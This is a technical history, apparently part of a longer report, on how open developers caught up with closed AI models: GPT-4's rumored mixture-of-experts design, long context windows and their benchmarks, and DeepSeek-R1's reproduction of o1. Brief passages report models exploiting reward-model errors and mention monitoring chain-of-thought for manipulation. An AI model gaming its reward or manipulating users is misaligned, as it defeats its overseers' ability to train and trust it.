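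The first claims about GPT-4's design appeared in a newsletter before the model's release. In January 2023, Dylan Patel (2023) estimated in *The AI Brick Wall* that a dense model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train, and one with 10 trillion about $30 billion. He wrote that OpenAI would use specific new techniques in GPT-4 to get past this limit, and that researchers had presented them at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

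In March, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, a paper by outside researchers, gave an alternative to its own estimate that GPT-4 had 17 trillion parameters. It suggested that a base model of around 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens was more realistic if GPT-4 scaled like the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. This figure was calculated from public papers and assumed a mixture-of-experts design, so it is not evidence that GPT-4 used one.

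On June 20, 2023, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part. His claim made news, though he also said he knew only "some rough numbers" about the model. Later that day Soumith Chintala, who had co-founded the PyTorch software project and worked at Meta, wrote that he might have heard the same. Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's Bing AI, had hinted at it the day before, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Parakhin said the least of the three, although he was the best placed to know because Microsoft was already using GPT-4 in Bing.

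Three weeks later, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) gave SemiAnalysis's subscribers a much more detailed account, citing many unnamed sources. Its contents soon leaked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, 120 layers, and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token. It was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens at a cost of about $63 million.

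Hotz's figures multiply to 1.76 trillion parameters and SemiAnalysis's to 1.78 trillion, although the two accounts disagree on the number and size of the experts. They may have drawn on the same source, with someone garbling the details, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

Patel and Wong also inferred from GPT-4's speed and price that it used only some of its parameters for each token. A dense model has to read all its parameters from memory for each token it writes. They estimated that a fast reader needs about 33 tokens a second. At that speed, a dense model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would have to read 67 terabytes a second, while eight H100s can read about 27. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips, for six cents per 1,000 tokens.

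This inference works only if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, a figure that came from their sources. They put the limit for a dense model on eight H100s at roughly 300 billion parameters, so a dense model with 200 billion might also have been fast enough. Customers could tell from the speed that each token required a limited amount of computation, but not whether the model had another trillion parameters that it didn't use for each token.

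In a March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Many people took this to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips and may have known the model's size, but it could also have taken the number from the press.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed any of this. GPT-4 probably did use a mixture of experts, since several well-connected people said so and nobody with direct knowledge seems to have contradicted them. The exact figures are much less certain. Outsiders are no more certain about later closed models. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's comparison, gives GPT-5.5 about 1.8 trillion parameters as well, and says people inferred its design from its speed and behavior.

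### The open models that followed

Six months after Hotz's interview, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, and several other mixture-of-experts models soon followed. The table gives parameters in billions.

| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active per token | Months after Hotz's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | December 2023 | 47 | 13 | 6 |
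| DeepSeekMoE (DeepSeek) | January 2024 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| Grok-1 (xAI) | March 2024 | 314 | about 79 | 9 |
| DBRX (Databricks) | March 2024 | 132 | 36 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | May 2024 | 236 | 21 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 18 |

Google also said in February 2024 that its closed model Gemini 1.5 Pro used a mixture-of-experts design, apparently seeing little harm in letting competitors know. Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, used the design too, as did Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July and OpenAI's gpt-oss in August. By then it was normal for large open-weight models.

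Mixtral came out 16 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and nine months after GPT-4's release. These are delays in adopting the design, not in matching GPT-4, because Mistral compared Mixtral with the weaker GPT-3.5.

### Did the GPT-4 claims cause the change?

The timing suggests that the claims about GPT-4 might have led other developers to adopt mixture-of-experts models. Meta and DeepSeek typically took about a year to adopt published pretraining methods, but two years passed between GLaM and Mixtral. Then four developers released such models within four months, all after the claims became public. Google's papers had shown that the method worked in experiments. The claims about GPT-4 suggested that the best model in the world depended on it, which is a stronger reason to put up with unstable training and large memory requirements. Similarly, GPT-3 had led Google and DeepMind to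 build large models.

But other things had changed too. Mistral and xAI were both founded in 2023, so they could hardly have released large models much earlier. ChatGPT had given developers millions of users to serve, which made a design with low running costs more attractive. And in November 2022, researchers published MegaBlocks, a free library for training experts efficiently without dropping tokens, and Databricks later used it for DBRX.

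Dylan Patel predicted in January 2023 that many companies would adopt the new efficiency techniques that year. He named MosaicML as one of them. Databricks bought the startup a few months later, and its team went on to build DBRX. Patel told Semafor that OpenAI and Google had already been through many of the expensive failures, often in public, so followers could reach the same point for less money.

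New hardware then gave developers more reason to use mixture-of-experts models. The Decoder reported in March 2024 that Nvidia's new Blackwell chips would run these models up to 30 times as fast as the H100, but dense models like GPT-3 only seven times as fast. The chips came too late to explain Mixtral or Grok-1, but they may have influenced the models of 2025.

The claims also contained little that would help anyone build such a model. Hotz said that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times and combined the results with "some little trick". Chintala had heard that the experts were trained on different data. Neither account matches the usual method, in which the router and all the experts train together. An engineer would have learned far more from the Switch Transformer paper.

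Meta's history is the best evidence that the claims about GPT-4 weren't enough on their own to make developers adopt mixture-of-experts models. Meta had built a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in 2021, and Chintala, one of the people who repeated the GPT-4 claim, worked there. Yet Meta said in July 2024 that it had chosen a dense design for Llama 3 to keep training stable. It didn't release a mixture-of-experts Llama until almost 22 months after Chintala's post.

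Most developers would probably have adopted the design by 2025 without hearing the claims about GPT-4. Those claims may have brought some early models forward by a few months, but release dates can't establish that.

Dated internal records would be better evidence, because they could show when a company first experimented with routers in its code or first allocated a large number of chips to those experiments. If Mistral, xAI and Databricks had begun serious work before June 2023, Hotz's interview couldn't have prompted it, though they might still have heard the same thing privately. Chintala wrote that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it aloud. Investigators would therefore also need to ask when each company's researchers first heard the rumor and whether it changed their plans.

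The models' designs are another clue, though a weak one. Mixtral and Grok-1 each have eight experts per layer, the number Hotz gave for GPT-4, and use two at a time, as in SemiAnalysis's account. But GShard and GLaM had already used two at a time, and eight is a convenient number for servers with eight chips. DeepSeek instead used large numbers of small experts, which neither account had described.

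## Long context windows

A model's context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once, including the user's documents, the conversation so far and the model's own answer. Its length is public because customers need to know it, whereas outsiders had to infer GPT-4's design from its speed, its price and rumors. Rivals matched the advertised lengths very quickly, but took much longer to build models that could use all the text in such long windows.

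### What a long window costs

Attention compares each token with every token before it, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n²/2* comparisons. A text of 8,000 tokens needs 32 million, and one of 100,000 tokens needs 5 billion. The longer text has 12.5 times as many tokens but needs 156 times as many comparisons.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* states the usual rule that doubling the context in a standard design takes four times the resources. This is true of attention, but the rest of the network handles each token separately, so its arithmetic only doubles. In a model with ordinary attention and GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, with 12,288 numbers to represent each token), attention would account for about 5% of the arithmetic at 8,000 tokens, 40% at 100,000 and 87% at a million. Reading 100,000 tokens would therefore take about 20 times as much arithmetic as reading 8,000.

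Long texts also take up a lot of memory. A model saves some of its results for every token it has read to avoid recalculating them, and this store is called the key-value cache. At two bytes per number, the same model would need a 38-gigabyte cache for 8,000 tokens and 472 gigabytes for 100,000, about the capacity of six H100 chips. FlashAttention reduces the memory that the comparisons need, and DeepSeek's latent attention shrinks the cache.

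### Public methods for extending the window

A model trained on short texts usually fails on long ones even if there is enough memory, because it has never encountered the later positions. Many open models mark positions with rotary encoding. It groups the numbers that attention compares into pairs and rotates pair *i* through an angle of *mθ_i*, where

*θ_i = 10,000^(−2i/d)*

Here *m* is the token's position, *d* is how many numbers there are, and *i* runs from 0 to *d/2* − 1. Only the difference between two tokens' angles affects the comparison, so the model responds to how far apart the tokens are. The first pairs turn quickly, which lets the model distinguish neighboring tokens. The last pairs turn slowly, which lets it track long distances. If *d* is 128, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to turn full circle. Meta trained the first LLaMA on 2,048 tokens at a time, so training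 covered only the first 14 degrees of that turn.

Position interpolation, which Meta researchers published in June 2023, lets a model handle longer texts by scaling token positions down to the range used in its training. To extend the window from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, it divides every position by 16, so token 32,000 gets position 2,000. About 1,000 further training steps were enough for the model to adapt. A hobbyist known as kaiokendev had independently discovered the same method and posted it online shortly before.

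Squeezing the positions makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN, released at the end of August 2023, deals with this by leaving the fast pairs alone, fully squeezing the slow ones and partly squeezing those in between. It also adjusts how sharply attention concentrates on the best matches. Its developers used it to extend Llama 2's context window to 128,000 tokens.

Ring attention, published by researchers at Berkeley in October 2023, addresses memory instead. It divides the text among chips arranged in a ring. Each chip compares its own tokens with the block of saved results it holds, while passing that block to the next chip and receiving another. After a full circuit, the chips have made every comparison. The total computation stays the same, but adding chips makes room for more text. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker et al., 2026) includes all three methods among the advances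 that made long contexts practical.

### Matching the advertised length

Claude's context window grew from 9,000 tokens to 100,000 on May 11, 2023. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) describes a test in which the company gave a Claude model all of *The Great Gatsby*, about 72,000 tokens, with one line changed. The model found the change in 22 seconds. Anthropic didn't explain how it had extended the window.

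The first open models with windows of similar length, the YaRN versions of Llama 2, followed in less than four months. The Chinese company 01.AI released a version of its open-weight Yi model with a 200,000-token window in November. OpenAI had also overtaken Anthropic by then, with a 128,000-token window in GPT-4 Turbo (Willison, 2023). Anthropic doubled Claude's window to 200,000 tokens later that month.

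Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on February 15, 2024, with an experimental context window of a million tokens for a limited group of developers (Google, 2024). Google kept its method for reaching a million tokens secret. The model's mixture-of-experts design doesn't explain it, because that design doesn't reduce the computation that attention requires.

In the same week that Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a million-token window, Berkeley researchers released LWM, an open model with 7 billion parameters and a window of the same length, which they had trained with ring attention. Google therefore had no lead over open developers in advertised length, although Velloso and Woodward (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*, called Gemini 1.5 Pro the first model with a million-token window.

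### How much of the window a model can use

Developers often demonstrated long windows with a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, showed how little this proves. The team, at Nvidia, wrote 13 tasks of four kinds:

- finding one or several hidden facts, sometimes among similar decoys;
- following a chain of variables, such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2;
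- picking out the most common words in a long list;
- answering a question when only a few of the supplied paragraphs are relevant.

The study tested 17 models on 500 examples of each task at six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. It defined a model's usable length as the longest at which the model scored above 85.6%, the score of a small Llama 2 model at 4,000 tokens. The table shows seven of the models.

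| Model | Advertised length | Usable length | Score at 4,000 | Score at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5% | 66.6% |
| GLM4 (9B) | 1 million | 64,000 | 94.7% | 83.1% |
| Yi (34B) | 200,000 | 32,000 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 extended by Gradient (70B) | 1 million | 16,000 | 95.1% | 72.1% |
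| LWM (7B) | 1 million | under 4,000 | 82.3% | 65.0% |

Many of these models did almost perfectly on the simple needle test, but that test missed mistakes like Yi's. When Hsieh and colleagues gave Yi an example followed by a 128,000-token list of words, more than 80% of its output was text copied from the example.

Training on longer text didn't reliably help. A version of LWM trained on up to a million tokens did worse at 256,000 tokens than one trained on up to 512,000. Larger models usually did better. The 34-billion-parameter Yi, for example, beat the 6-billion version. But GLM4, with only 9 billion parameters, beat GPT-4 at 128,000 tokens, so size can't have been the only obstacle.

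RULER's tasks are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues couldn't confirm that scores on them predict performance on real documents. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Even so, a model that can't follow a chain of variables through 32,000 tokens is unlikely to analyze a million tokens of contracts well.

### Harder tests

Later tests require models to combine information from many places. *CorpusQA* (2026) asks questions about whole collections of documents. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82.0% and the best open model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 78.1%. At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.7% and the open-weight MiniMax-M1 scored 11.6%. Part of that gap may exist because MiniMax-M1 is a weaker model in general, but the scores at 128,000 tokens did not show how far behind an open model could be at a million.

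Qin and colleagues studied which long texts are difficult for models. They put together 6,550 questions based on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and marked the evidence needed for each answer, which was typically less than 1% of the text. They then tested two closed and two open models. All four did much worse on longer texts when the evidence was scattered, but their scores held fairly steady when it was close together. Doubling the number of dependent reasoning steps lowered scores about as much as doubling the length of the text.

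*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several closed models and some open ones did well on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens, but that every model's performance fell sharply as the tasks got harder. The closed models therefore have the same weakness as the open ones.

### Two delays for each release

It is harder to tell how long rivals took to achieve comparable results than how long they took to offer the same advertised length. Hsieh and colleagues didn't test Claude, so the closest substitute is GPT-4, which had a slightly longer window. GLM4, released in June 2024, was the first open model in their results to match GPT-4 at 128,000 tokens. For Gemini, the date depends on the test. In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its open-weight MiniMax-Text-01 had outscored Gemini 1.5 Pro on RULER at a million tokens,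 but the model's successor, MiniMax-M1, later did badly on CorpusQA.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the first open model with strong results at a million tokens on that harder test. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives it 62.0%, compared with 53.8% for Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from tests DeepSeek ran itself. *RealCLI* (2026) lists the series as released in April 2026.

| Closed release | Same advertised length in an open model | Comparable results from an open model |
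|---|---|---|
| Claude, 100,000 tokens, May 2023 | Llama 2 with YaRN, August 2023: under 4 months | GLM4, June 2024: about 13 months, using GPT-4 in place of Claude |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1 million tokens, February 2024 | LWM, February 2024: no delay | MiniMax-Text-01, January 2025: 11 months on RULER; DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026: at most 26 months on CorpusQA |

The 26-month delay is an upper limit because DeepSeek had to beat a Gemini model much newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and an untested open model may have matched 1.5 Pro earlier. All of these delays are measured from release.

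Secrecy can't account for all of the longer delays. Public methods had already solved the problem of tracking word positions in long text and made it possible to divide the memory among chips. Developers still had to train a capable model on enough suitable long text and test it on more than finding hidden sentences. Google may have had a secret that made this easier, but differences in money, data and experience would have produced a similar gap.

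Some developers also had little reason to hurry. OpenAI offered a million tokens in GPT-4.1 in April 2025, 14 months after Google's announcement, but GPT-5.2 had only 400,000. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested models in February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still had a 200,000-token window and four leading open models had between 130,000 and 260,000. Anthropic and OpenAI had the staff and chips to offer longer windows, but they may have decided that few customers would pay for them.

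### A million tokens in 2026

Million-token windows then became common within a few months. Anthropic made one generally available for Claude Opus 4.6 by March. DeepSeek-V4 followed in April and the open-weight MiniMax M3 in June. According to Qin and colleagues, leading closed models and the open-weight GLM-5.3 all had million-token windows by autumn.

Published methods for reducing the number of comparisons helped the open developers. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced in 2025, uses a first pass that takes little compute to pick the *k* most relevant earlier tokens and runs full attention only on those, so the number of comparisons in full attention grows with *kn* instead of *n²*. *CypherTurn* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the developer of GLM, adopted the technique for GLM-5. Another open-weight model in that study has a million-token window and restricts six of every seven attention layers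 to the latest 128 tokens, so at full length it makes about a seventh of the usual comparisons.

DeepSeek-V4 goes further by merging the cached results of neighboring tokens before choosing among them. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its previous model, V3.2, would need. Because DeepSeek published the design and the weights, rivals can copy both.

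Anthropic still had a measurable advantage when DeepSeek tested V4-Pro. DeepSeek used CorpusQA and MRCR, a test in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model has to reproduce its earlier answer to one of them.

| Test at 1 million tokens, run by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 92.9% | 83.5% | 76.3% |
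| CorpusQA | 71.7% | 62.0% | 53.8% |

Claude scored nine to ten points higher than DeepSeek's model on both tests. Google had introduced the million-token window, but its model scored lower than either of them. DeepSeek left GPT-5.4 out of the comparison because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of DeepSeek's requests.

Scores from different publishers can't show which developer leads now. Anthropic reported 78.3% for Opus 4.6 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a harder version of MRCR with eight similar requests, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing such scores across publishers, even for the same version, because companies use different settings.

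OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports the best recent result from a developer's own tests. Astra scored 96.3% on the eight-request test for texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave no scores for its rivals. AnotherWrapper, a website that collects published scores, lists Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.3 higher, at 98.1% (*Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*, 2026).

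Closed models probably still have an advantage over open ones at a million tokens, given Anthropic's lead in DeepSeek's tests and the size of OpenAI's later improvement. Measuring that advantage would require testing the newest closed models and open ones such as GLM-5.3 under the same conditions, preferably on tasks with scattered evidence, since Astra's score leaves little room for improvement on MRCR.

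## Reasoning models from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published the model's results but kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics, along with a paper explaining most of its method. The episode is a good test of whether rivals can reproduce a method once they have seen its results.

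### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working out an answer. Researchers had known since 2022 that asking a model for one improves its results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that o1 had learned to use its chain of thought better through large-scale reinforcement learning. With training, it got better at correcting its mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones, and trying another approach when the first one failed.

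Rivals probably learned the most from two charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. The scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and also with more time to think about each problem. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on average, o1-preview 44.6%, and the finished o1, which hadn't been released yet, 74.4%.

OpenAI didn't explain how it rewarded o1 during training, which problems it used, which model it started from or how much compute the training took. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model. Its reasons included user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI also wanted to be able to monitor the raw reasoning for problems such as signs that a model was manipulating a user, and thought this would work only if it didn't train the reasoning to look acceptable.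 But it published several examples of o1-preview's raw reasoning, so competitors knew what they were trying to produce.

### The first guesses

The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialized extension of the old trick of telling a model to think step by step. Many others expected something more elaborate. By late 2024, outsiders were considering four main explanations:

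- The model writes many solutions, a checker picks out the correct ones, and the model trains on those.
- A second model, called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.
- A tree search, like the one in AlphaGo, explores many possible continuations and follows the most promising.
- The model trains on examples in which someone makes a mistake and then corrects it.

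Outsiders had good reasons to suspect that o1 relied on step-by-step scoring and search. Hunter Lightman, one of its developers, had led OpenAI's published work on process reward models. The investor Sequoia Capital likened o1 to AlphaGo in its introduction to the interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. OpenAI's announcement also reported that o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts at each problem. OpenAI had added this step for the test, but a reader could easily have taken it for the secret behind the model itself.

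*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek tried both process reward models and tree search and gave them up. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was right. A model trained against a process reward model also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game can. When DeepSeek limited the branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions, and the team couldn't train a second model good enough to guide it.

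A published recipe would have saved DeepSeek the time it spent on these failures. It's unclear how much time that was, but the failures are the most direct evidence that hiding the recipe slowed a rival at all.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It took the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, gave it problems with known answers, and rewarded it for getting them right. An automated checker compared final answers in mathematics with the correct ones and ran the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a second reward for keeping the reasoning in a marked section, separate from the final answer. It did not score the reasoning itself. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero because it was trained on no example solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

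The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, needs a second large model to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. That is difficult when the answer is thousands of tokens long and the model may later throw out what it has written. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results. The advantage of answer *i* is

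*A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)*

where *r_i* is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. If we ignore the reward for format, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or −0.58. Training makes every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

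For each answer, the algorithm then maximizes

*min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD*

Here *ρ* is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps *ρ* within the stated range, so raising a good answer's probability beyond it brings no further gain. The last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, as in RLHF. DeepSeek kept the penalty small (*β* = 0.001) and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over the whole run. When DeepSeek later trained R1, it set *ε* to 10, which let a good answer become 11 times as likely before the limit applied, compared with a common limit of 1.2 times for PPO.

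GRPO probably wasn't essential. Guo and colleagues compared it with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse when one setting was left at the default in most open software, but almost as well once they tuned it. GRPO didn't need that tuning or the memory for the second model. Lambert thinks the rewards and the problems matter most, and that developers can substitute one algorithm for another.

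### From R1-Zero to R1

At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 5.3 million answers in total. The run took a little over eight days on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared in the first 4,000 steps and became frequent only after about 8,000.

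The method worked only if the starting model was capable enough. DeepSeek had first tried general models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers got longer and made no real progress on AIME. The method began to work well with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A developer that had tried the same idea earlier on a small model might reasonably have dropped it.

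R1-Zero was awkward to use, since it mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore went back to the pretrained model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten in a more natural style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers again, adding a reward for staying in one language.
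3. It had this model write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on about 600,000 of them plus 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.
4. It finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400 steps, it added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek used the reward models only at the end of training because longer training against them led the model to exploit their errors. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and since updated, adds that reasoning skills are fragile early in training and need the more reliable rewards first.

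| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, finished | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The four training stages made R1 a far better assistant than R1-Zero but hardly any better at AIME. R1-Zero's simple recipe was therefore nearly enough for a rival that wanted only the mathematical ability.

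DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1-Zero, R1 and their training data at $294,000, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. The figure excludes staff costs, failed attempts and the far more expensive pretraining of V3.

### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint reported that R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME 2024. The revised paper, whose peer-reviewed version *Nature* published that September, gives 77.9%. According to the revised paper, the score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps. The January figure may come from before that change. R1's score was 79.8% in both versions.

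OpenAI's December version of o1 scored 79.2% on the 2024 exams, effectively tying with R1, since the exams had only 30 problems in total. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble using the model from mainland China. The 2025 exam was a fairer comparison because neither model could have seen it in training, and there R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

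R1 also did about as well as o1 in competitive programming. It did worse on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%) and on a test of editing code (53.3% against 61.7%). OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December. Lambert thought R1 was roughly as good as o1, but said that if he had to choose, he would guess OpenAI's model was better.

### Counting the delay

DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on November 20, 2024, and claimed it matched o1-preview on AIME. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview followed later that month and scored 50.0% in DeepSeek's tests, slightly above OpenAI's reported score for o1-preview.

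The delay is longer when measured from first use. Buck estimated that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, which would mean it had the method by about November 2023. That month, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve simple mathematics problems. OpenAI later renamed the project Strawberry, a name Sequoia Capital also uses for o1.

| Model | Released | Days after o1-preview | Months after November 2023 |
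|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 | 12 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | January 20, 2025 | 130 | 14 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 | 15 |

Meta and DeepSeek typically took about a year to adopt pretraining methods that others had published in full. DeepSeek reproduced o1's results in about a third of that time, even though OpenAI had not published its method. This was partly because post-training is quicker than pretraining and DeepSeek already had most of what it needed. Chain-of-thought prompting, reinforcement learning on language models and GRPO were all public before September 2024, and DeepSeek's base model, V3, was ready by December. The Allen Institute for AI also published reinforcement learning with checkable answers in November, as part of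 Tülu 3, though it usually trained for hundreds of steps and DeepSeek trained for thousands.

DeepSeek probably lacked confidence that such a simple approach would keep working at a much larger scale, and OpenAI's announcement supplied it. In this case, showing the result seems to have been almost enough to let a rival reproduce it, at least one with a strong pretrained model and experienced staff. OpenAI gained more from the ten months when nobody outside knew what it had than from hiding the details afterward.

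DeepSeek may have started before o1 was announced. Guo and colleagues describe a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024. Their wording could mean that they ran it before o1 came out, or only that the model was older than o1. If they ran it first, they had found the basic idea independently, and we can infer little from the 130 days about what they learned from o1.

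Kimi k1.5 makes independent discovery more plausible. Moonshot released it on the same day as R1 and reported 77.5% on AIME. Like R1, it used neither tree search nor process reward models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes its algorithm as subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the answers in the example above would get 0.75 and −0.25. The two companies reached nearly the same method with slightly different mathematics. They could have worked independently, or ideas could have passed between them, since Chinese laboratories share a good deal.

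Google and Anthropic kept their recipes secret, so the table shows only when they had models that behaved in a similar way.

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that, without the strictest security, the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had the reasoning breakthrough seven months later, and nothing known about R1 requires a leak to explain it. Better security inside OpenAI might have protected the method during the ten months before o1's release, but it could have done little to stop a rival with the right staff from working it out after reading the announcement.

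OpenAI's commercial advantage also shrank. It was charging $60 per million output tokens for o1 when R1 launched at $2.19, according to Interconnects. Some of that difference reflected the cost of running long reasoning, but OpenAI could also charge more while it had the only such model on sale.

### Whether DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. It didn't publish the evidence at the time. If R1 got its ability this way, that would be distillation, not a reproduction of OpenAI's method.

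In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues say V3's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. The team denies deliberately including OpenAI's output in the final phase of pretraining, when developers often add especially good data.

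Those web pages can't explain much of R1-Zero's progress. V3's data ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview was released, so the answers on those pages must have come from older models, and GPT-4o could solve only about 9% of AIME problems. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, so there was little of it to copy. R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME and improved by training on its own attempts, which a program marked right or wrong.

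The experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B supports the same conclusion. Alibaba had released that model before anyone could have trained it on o1's reasoning, yet after reinforcement learning it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

Distillation could still have helped in two places. A pretrained model that has read many worked solutions, including some by OpenAI's models, starts with better attempts for reinforcement learning to select from, as Guo and colleagues recognize. R1 also reused some of V3's post-training data for writing and general questions. If DeepSeek copied answers deliberately, that is a likelier place for them than the mathematics, where it had its own model's checked solutions. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because DeepSeek hasn't released the data. (Later disputes about distillation involve other models and better evidence.)

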